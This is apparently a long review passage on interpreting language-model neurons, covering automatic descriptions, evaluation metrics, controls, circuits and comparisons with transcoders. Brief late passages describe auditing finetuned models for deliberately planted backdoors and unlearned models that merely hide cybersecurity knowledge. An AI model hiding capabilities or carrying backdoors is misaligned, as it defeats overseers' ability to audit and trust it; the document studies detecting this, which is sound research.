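In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues improved the method and applied it to all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, for less than five cents per neuron. For each sign of a neuron's activation, they had a language model write 25 candidate descriptions and kept the one with the highest score. For one neuron, the candidates ranged from a vague phrase about technical information, which scored 0.01, to a list of word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. On new texts for 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61, and a human expert's averaged 0.55.

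When Choi and colleagues scored the same two sets of descriptions with a different simulator, the averages were only 0.38 and 0.34, so these figures don't mean that descriptions had become four times as good since 2023. A score depends on the simulator, the texts and the model under study, so later work can't be measured against a single best score. This includes newer systems such as *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several AI agents to describe polysemantic neurons, and the prediction and simulation tests that Goodfire's researchers published in 2026. The number of descriptions has grown. In November 2026, *The Residual Stream*, the blog of Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up neurons, announced that the site had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community.

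### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that fit their descriptions (precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the inputs on which the neurons fired (recall). The test was strict about recall because it counted any activation above zero as firing, however weak.

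The original scores missed these errors because Bills and colleagues scored each description on the five texts that activated the neuron most strongly and five random texts. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". The description fits the five strongest texts, and only a text containing "2001" can reveal the mistake. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that five random texts include one is about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by having a language model write sentences to fit each description, whether or not the neuron fired on them.

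Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show how different measures reward different mistakes. Their example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

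If a neuron responds to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" on precision, so neither measure alone can identify the right description. People who check only whether a description fits a neuron's top pictures are in effect measuring recall, so they will tend to accept descriptions that are too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks on the measures. One randomly removes half of the correct labels for a concept, and the other adds wrong ones. A measure fails if its score doesn't drop. Only five of 18 measures passed both, including correlation, IoU and F1, which combines precision and recall. Correlation failed when they calculated it on a mixture of top and random texts, as Bills and colleagues had done.

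### Weaker activations can mean something else

A description of a neuron's strongest activations may not fit its weaker ones, as Zimmermann and colleagues' tests with less extreme pictures suggested. Choi and colleagues noticed that behaviour they wanted to explain sometimes depended on activations below the range their descriptions covered.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose describing each part of a neuron's range separately. They collect its activations on texts about one topic, calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, and assign the topic the range

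μ − τσ to μ + τσ

where τ sets the width. If a neuron's activations on technology news have a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4, then with τ = 1 the range for technology is 1.6 to 2.4.

One neuron in a Llama model responded to technology news within a range of activations. Texts near the middle of that range were about microprocessors. Those near the top mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and those near the bottom mixed it with sport or world news. Changing only the activations within a topic's range harmed performance on other topics by up to 25 percentage points less than masking the whole neuron. Part of this benefit is unsurprising because the narrower intervention changes fewer activations.

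The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the residual stream, not elements of an MLP block, and the topics came from labelled datasets. The results don't show how often MLP neurons change meaning with activation strength, but anyone can check a particular neuron by sampling texts from its full range of activations. For a gated neuron, that range includes negative activations. Choi and colleagues describe one neuron that has positive activations on phrases such as "east coast" and negative activations on places in the Pacific Northwest.

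### The same neuron in another dataset

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that a description of a neuron can seem to hold on one set of texts but fail on another. BERT is a language model from 2018, and the study's "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a sentence. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, it responded to historical events with a date at the beginning. On sentences from novels, it responded to characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

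To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used four datasets with a total of 624,712 sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were random or the ones that most strongly activated a neuron or a random direction. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of 25 neurons, 82% of 33 random directions and 14% of 29 random sets of sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

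The team traces the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along an axis are therefore often similar to one another, even if the axis has no general meaning. In another dataset, the furthest sentences come from a different region and share a different pattern.

Some patterns did hold across datasets. The team checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this was true of 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs. About 1.6% of pairs changed in the same direction in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce.

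The tie between neurons and random directions is only weak evidence against MLP neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates that no nonlinearity acts on separately, so there was little reason to expect them to be special. The dataset problem is more general, because any unit's top examples can reflect the dataset they came from.

### A correct description of tuning can leave out effect

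Even a description that predicts every activation of a neuron may leave out their effect on the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely to come next, or it might help the model count sentences.

Bills and colleagues also had a score that takes the model's output into account. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They then compared this with the change from using the neuron's average activation:

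ablation score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

If the two changes are 0.004 and 0.010, the score is 0.6. This score gives more weight to activations that matter to the model, but it still doesn't reveal the neuron's effect. The paper mostly used correlation instead, because it took less compute and seemed a reasonable substitute.

Huang and colleagues tested more directly how neurons affect a model's output. For example, a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it had for 2000 should change the answer to 2001. They tried such swaps on groups of neurons for several concepts. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions usually did no better than random ones, except for numbers. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations followed the concept did much better, so the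 poor results were at least partly due to the descriptions.

No single neuron changed an answer in these tests. But a swap counted as a success only if the model gave the expected new answer, so a neuron that slightly shifted the probabilities would have counted as a failure. In the earlier ski-resort tests on an image network, however, removing the snow detector alone lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%, as Feucht and Bau note.

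### Controls for descriptions that look good

A score of 0.6 means little without a baseline. One baseline comes from using the same procedure to describe and score random directions in the same layer. Comparing the scores shows whether neurons are easier to describe than random directions, as the rotation tests did for image networks.

A comparison between neurons and other directions is fair only if both have the same freedom to be adjusted. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in one layer of GPT-2 and adjusted them to raise their scores, reaching an average of 0.72, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. This shows that high-scoring directions exist, but the neurons weren't adjusted, so the comparison isn't fair. Huang and colleagues show how much extra freedom can matter. When they matched single neurons with a description, random neurons had an F1 of 0.00 and the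 right neurons had 0.56. When they fitted weighted sums of 16 neurons to the description, random neurons reached 0.69 and the right neurons 0.73.

A second control is an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model describe the features and use the descriptions to identify the tokens that activated them. The scores for trained and random versions were similar in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but differed more in small models. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

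Random networks can score well because they still preserve information about the input token. Their features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained model, features became less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers. A good score therefore shows that a description fits the feature, but the feature may not be a product of training. The experiment used autoencoder features and did not measure the corresponding scores for MLP neurons.

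When researchers search through many neurons, some will also seem to match a description by chance. If someone tests 10,000 neurons that have no link with sentiment and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive each time, about 500 will seem to have one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, because the researchers had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

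Researchers also need to repeat the measurement to learn how much the result varies by chance, as Wilam did by generating every prompt twice. If a description scores 0.62 on one sample of texts and 0.57 on another, a score of 0.60 for an alternative doesn't show that it is better or worse.

### Predictions that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that work on single neurons has relied too much on intuition and appealing pictures, and that researchers should make claims that a result could contradict. They show how to improve a claim in stages, starting with the claim that selective neurons are the foundation of a network. No result could contradict this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning. The claim that selective neurons exist is testable, but confirming it shows little. A better claim is that deleting these neurons will lower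 the network's accuracy.

Deletion experiments are strongest when they test a specific feature against a rival explanation. If single neurons matter, deleting neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and deleting more selective neurons should do more damage. If combinations of neurons matter more, deleting a direction that responds to curves should do more damage than deleting any single neuron. This comparison needs care because, as with SVCCA, being free to choose any direction gives combinations an advantage over single neurons.

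Vague wording can also make a description hard to disprove. Huang and colleagues found that over 30% of the GPT-2 descriptions contained the phrase "related to". If a neuron is described as responding to "pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether pasta counts, and someone who has already seen the activations can choose whichever answer fits them. Writing the list of test inputs before looking at the activations prevents this.

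*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that a claim meant to help fix a model needs a stable unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success. Since neurons can change during training, a description should at least specify the checkpoint it applies to.

### Testing a weekday neuron

Huang and colleagues tested the description "days of the week" for one neuron. The neuron fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class. It didn't fire on "Thursday" at the start of a sentence about groceries, but it did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The tests below are proposed follow-ups with made-up results.

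The neuron might fail to respond to Thursdays, or it might fail to respond to any weekday at the start of a text, where GPT-2 uses a different token because no space precedes the word. Swapping the two days between the sentences would distinguish these possibilities. The Philadelphia sentence suggests that the neuron may also respond to holidays, so the test list should include "Independence Day", "Christmas" and uses of "independence" unrelated to the holiday.

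Suppose the neuron fires on the names of all seven days, but only when they follow another word. The researcher narrows the description accordingly and predicts a precision and recall of at least 0.8 on new texts from news, novels and conversations. Precision is 0.85. Day names account for 95% of the strongest tenth of activations but only 40% of the weaker ones, so the description is right about the strong activations but incomplete for the weaker ones. A second sample gives nearly the same figures.

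The researcher then looks for equally good weekday detectors among random directions in the same MLP block and among neurons in a copy of the model with random weights. A random network could easily contain a neuron that responds to the token "Wednesday", but a neuron that responds to all seven days and little else would be much more surprising. Finding none in the random copy would therefore support the view that training produced this category.

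Finally, the researcher predicts from the neuron's output vector that it makes times of day more likely. Mean ablation should then make "morning" and "evening" less likely after "every Wednesday" but not after "every winter", and it should have a larger effect than ablating random neurons that are equally active. If nothing changes, the description of the neuron's tuning may still be correct, but the claim that the neuron has this effect on its own has failed. Other weekday neurons may have the same effect, so the next test would ablate them together.

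## Can neurons serve as the units for explaining a language model?

To explain a whole language model through its neurons, most of the neurons have to be describable, and the descriptions together have to account for what the model does. By 2023, many researchers thought this was out of reach and had turned to features that a second network learns from the model's activations. Several studies from 2026 argue for going back to neurons. Their evidence is good for strong activations and simple tasks, but much more limited for weak activations and complicated behaviour.

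### Why researchers left neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with only one layer and 512 ReLU neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Human ratings suggested that most neurons were just as hard to interpret. The median neuron scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, which, as Cammarata explains, meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

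Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train models with cleaner neurons by forcing the activations to be sparse, in some cases allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. That limit rules out superposition, because no feature can be spread over several neurons, but neurons still responded to unrelated things.

They explain why using a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. Suppose four kinds of text, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each has its own correct next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. This argument assumes that neurons are scarce, so it doesn't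 show that a large model has to mix unrelated things.

The team then trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations and argued that the typical learned feature was interpretable. They also said that a useful set of units should let researchers tell when each unit is active and how changing it affects later layers, and that the units together should explain a significant part of what the MLP block does.

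Learned features don't fully meet the last condition because a dictionary doesn't reproduce the activations exactly. According to *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), replacing activations in GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstructions raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Using neurons introduces no such error because an MLP block's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions.

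### Small circuits made of neurons

Earlier comparisons found that explaining a behaviour took far fewer learned features than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP block's output as neurons, although that output has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the block instead.

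Their main test was again the choice between singular and plural verbs, this time in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit for each of four sentence types and 40 pairs to test it. To test a circuit, they set the neurons outside it to their mean activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(model) − m(none))

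Here m is the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one, and m(none) is its value when all the neurons are ablated. If m is 4.0 in the full model, 0.2 with all the neurons ablated and 3.9 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.7 / 3.8, or 0.97. A second measure, completeness, is the value of the same formula when only the circuit is ablated, so it is near 0 for a good circuit.

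To choose the neurons for a circuit, the team estimated how much each one contributes to m. A common method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value in one sentence of a pair to its value in the other, and averages the gradient of m along the way. The team compared this with RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation instead of ten:

attribution = (activation in the original sentence − activation in the altered sentence) × gradient of m

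RelP simplifies the gradient by holding constant the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the factor in Swish that switches a neuron on or off. Where two quantities multiply each other, it also halves the gradient for each. The earlier gated neuron had a gate sum of 3, another sum of 2 and an activation of about 5.7. Its fixed factor is about 0.95, so the activation is 0.95 × 3 × 2. Without the halving, each sum would get credit for the full 5.7, which would count the activation twice. Halving gives each sum about 2.86, so the credits add up to the activation.

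Circuits built from activations inside the block were about 100 times smaller than those built from its output, and RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders. In a model with 458,752 neurons, about 200 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two. Results from two Gemma models supported this conclusion.

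The experiment shows that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits, but it doesn't test whether the neurons are as easy to understand as the features. A circuit also includes connections, and there can be too many of them for a person to read, even if 200 descriptions would be manageable. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions, the team needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

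In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The team found 257 neurons with high attributions and chose 23 whose automatically generated descriptions, from Choi and colleagues, were especially meaningful. These neurons fell into six groups, including one for Texas, one for capitals and one for saying "Austin". Other researchers had found the same groups using learned features in a different model.

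Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen number changed the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. In Huang and colleagues' earlier tests, no single neuron had changed an answer. But because the team picked the 23 neurons for their descriptions, the result gives little evidence about whether the other 234 make sense.

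### A few strong activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues looked beyond single tasks to study the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They asked whether the neurons are sparse, whether each has only a few functions, and whether short descriptions can predict their activity.

The paper tested sparsity by setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran, which raised the loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the probability that the model typically gives the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. This is a small drop for such a large cut, but the average loss can hide damage to particular abilities. The paper also discusses restoring reasoning with double-negative activations, in which both of a gated neuron's weighted sums are negative.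 These activations are usually weak because the Swish function never falls below about −0.28. Some weak activations therefore seem to matter for reasoning.

The 92.2% figure also leaves out some of the model's neurons. As inneratom-ai explains, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but they also kept every neuron in a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all of them together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Models without separate experts need more. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% and the largest needed 21.5%.

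Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron and how later neurons use its output. They grouped cases with similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one with by far the largest effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

Two unrelated topics can belong to the same mode if they activate a neuron through the same route and later neurons use the result in the same way. Tigges and colleagues defined modes this way because what counts as a single concept depends on the person judging, and responses that look unrelated may serve the same computation. Their result therefore doesn't directly contradict the low ratings in Bricken and colleagues' study, which measured whether a person could make sense of a neuron. Some consistency between cases is also unsurprising, because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual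 stream.

Descriptions written by AI agents predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the test used random text for comparison, which may not reveal that a description is too broad, the same problem as with the GPT-2 descriptions. For the Colorado neuron, "places in the western United States" would probably score almost as well as "Colorado".

A description that scores well on such a test can also produce many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose that a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and that predictions based on the description are wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. Among 1,000 passages, these predictions would wrongly flag about 50 and would usually catch the one on which the neuron fires. The neuron would therefore fire on only about 2% of the flagged passages.

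Another test, similar to the ablation score of Bills and colleagues, replaced real activations with ones predicted from a description. For strong activations, the predictions reversed 73% of the ablation damage that the test could have reversed. The share of the total damage reversed can be smaller. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the test could reverse at most 0.008 of that, 73% would be 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage.

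The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most, since a wrong description would be unlikely to lead to such a text. Other things might still activate the neuron too.

### Reading a neuron by what it adds

A neuron can look more mixed in its tuning than in its effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), who worked in a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic, therefore start from the output vector in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They translate it into words with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens gives every token a score:

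token scores = W J v

Here v is the neuron's output vector. J is a matrix that describes how, on average over many texts, a small change to the residual stream at that layer affects the model's final vectors at the same position and later ones. W is the matrix that turns a final vector into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the neuron tends to make the model output.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron makes "John" more likely in both cases. The neuron looks polysemantic from these inputs alone, and its automatic description, which is based on what activates it, doesn't mention John. The neuron's activation is negative when its gate is open, so a reader has to reverse its output vector before translating it.

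Shone and Dunlap use this approach to answer three objections to neurons:

| Objection | What they found |
|---|---|
| A neuron fires on unrelated inputs | In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once |
| The way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer | A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers |
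| Facts are spread over many neurons | Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts |

The first answer depends on what counts as one concept. The apostle John and a password cracker have little in common except a name, so the neuron seems to represent a word more than an idea. This distinction may not matter if later layers only need the word, but it would matter if the neuron made the model treat the two Johns as the same person.

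The J-lens also has limits. It describes effects in terms of tokens, so it would probably reveal little about a neuron like the one in GPT-2 that changes the model's confidence without favouring any token. It averages over contexts, so a neuron with opposite effects in two contexts could appear to have none. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to this average, and they developed a version that mostly discards those positions.

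The second answer seems to conflict with *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), which explains that applying W directly to a vector works near the end of a model but often fails in earlier layers, because the vectors there aren't yet in the same coordinates as the output. Both could be true if the coordinates change slowly over most of the model and more quickly in a few layers. Moving a neuron's output by a few layers would then do little harm, while reading an early vector as if it came from the last layer would still often fail.

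### Neurons as detectors and controls

A method of explanation is more convincing if it helps with practical tasks. In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could be used to detect harmful text and change a model's behaviour. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons using the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readouts. This required no labelled examples or further training.

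These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. This is expected, because a classifier can combine information from many neurons and is trained on labelled examples of what it should find. Neurons may be most useful when no labelled examples exist yet.

Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. That is a modest standard, because *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering language models, found that prompting steered two Gemma models better than all the existing methods it compared, including sparse autoencoders.

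Neurons may have a clearer advantage for showing how further training has changed a model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after finetuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. Researchers had deliberately trained hidden behaviours into some of the finetuned models, such as a backdoor that a particular input activates. The comparison helped an auditor find such behaviours.

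The team also concluded that finetuning reuses functions that neurons learned in the original training. If this is generally true, descriptions of neurons in a base model would remain useful after finetuning, and an auditor could focus on the neurons that changed. Finetuning would then differ from the long pretraining run in which Wilam found that which neurons carried a construct kept changing.

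Similar reuse occurs with directions that aren't single neurons. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model stops and reconsiders its reasoning. They found a direction in a base Llama model's activations that caused backtracking when they added it to the activations of a version finetuned to reason. The finetuning had put an existing direction to a new use. The reuse of earlier functions is therefore not a reason to prefer neurons over other units.

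Shone and Dunlap's last case was unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They tested publicly available models that developers had trained to forget cybersecurity material. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in a way that resembled a backdoor. Someone who looked only at the models' answers could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

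### What learned features add

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between neurons and learned features. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. It can therefore replace the block, using more features than the block has neurons, with only a few active for each token.

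To make the comparison fair, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neuron activations, treated the positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate units, and looked at models from several families:

| Test | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the model's next-token predictions | Better, after training a linear correction | Worse |
| Reproducing the MLP block's output | Worse | Better |
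| Telling texts apart by a unit's strongest activations | About equal | About equal |
| Telling texts apart by its whole range of activations | Worse | Better |
| Firing most strongly on a particular two-word phrase | Almost never | For 75.6% of the phrases |

Neurons did badly on the first test until the researchers trained a matrix to correct their combined output. The replacement that beat the transcoders therefore included both neurons and this matrix, which would also need an explanation. The result still suggests that some of what transcoders reproduce has little effect on the model's predictions.

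The phrase test shows that a larger dictionary can help. Individual phrases are rare and far outnumber neurons, so a dense model can't have a separate neuron for each phrase. Mixture-of-experts models have more neurons, and in one Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model, neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases.

Many learned features were close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a feature as a neuron feature if both its input and output directions closely matched those of one neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9% to 37.1% of the dictionary but 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations, with the higher figures in the larger models. They were rare in early layers. In a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, a neuron feature typically fired about a third as often as its neuron, so the transcoder was partly filtering out the neuron's less relevant activations.

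To find out which features follow the model's own computation, the researchers compared how small changes to the input affect the transcoder and the original block. The full transcoder matched the block only loosely, with a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. The neuron features alone gave about the same value and the other features alone gave about 0.05, so the other features contributed almost nothing to the agreement.

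Neuron features were also the most likely to reappear when a transcoder was retrained from another seed. In one layer, only about 22,000 of the transcoder's million features appeared in both runs. That is barely more than the 20,480 units in the layer itself, counting each neuron once for each sign.

Training may partly explain this. In one type of transcoder, many features other than neuron features stayed close to their random starting weights, so they may never have learned much. In another type, most active features moved far from their starting weights, and a substantial number reappeared across seeds without matching a neuron. Better training might therefore find more structure beyond single neurons.

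One example suggests that such structure exists. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active, none of them specific to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated the meaning "red". Here the learned features made the neurons easier to understand, a more limited use than replacing them.

### Objections to the return to neurons

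Most of the encouraging results concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues attribute most of a neuron's influence to activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons became harder to tell apart when they sampled the whole range. Cammarata replies that weak activations usually add related things, as in the *Titanic* neuron. The small rise in loss after removing weak activations is better evidence, because it measures their effect. But thousands of weak activations can matter together, and removing them appears to damage reasoning, so average loss isn't enough to dismiss them.

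The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of activations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so researchers should test neurons on more than familiar text. The suggested test inputs include patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense, unusual tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get round safety rules. Another suggested test is whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than a simple baseline of reading the prompt.

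Shone and Dunlap's work on hidden behaviours partly answers this objection, because an auditor doesn't know in advance which prompt will reveal a backdoor. The tests in which agents wrote record-breaking texts also went beyond existing data. Neither shows that a description based on ordinary text still holds when someone tries to manipulate the model.

In mixture-of-experts models, some of the neurons' apparent clarity may also come from the router, which selects the tokens that reach an expert's neurons. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. No one has yet run this control on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

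Readable neurons may also fail to explain complex behaviour, because large models use so many of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its loss within the 2.9% limit. The verb agreement circuit needs only 200 because it explains one choice between two words, with the other neurons kept at their averages. The 286,000 have to preserve everything the model predicts, with the others set to zero. Answering a single narrow question may therefore take only hundreds of neurons.

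Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even hundreds of neurons are too many for a person to follow easily. They propose grouping neurons with similar roles and having a model describe each group. This could make large circuits manageable, but some of the explanation would then be in terms of groups rather than neurons, and the group descriptions would need to be tested as carefully as those of single neurons.

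Some computations only make sense when neurons are studied as a group. Shabalin and Piotrowski discuss earlier work that traced ordinary addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Like the neurons in the modular addition networks, these respond in waves with different periods, and the answer depends on how the waves combine. When the researchers removed the contributions of the matching transcoder features, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.
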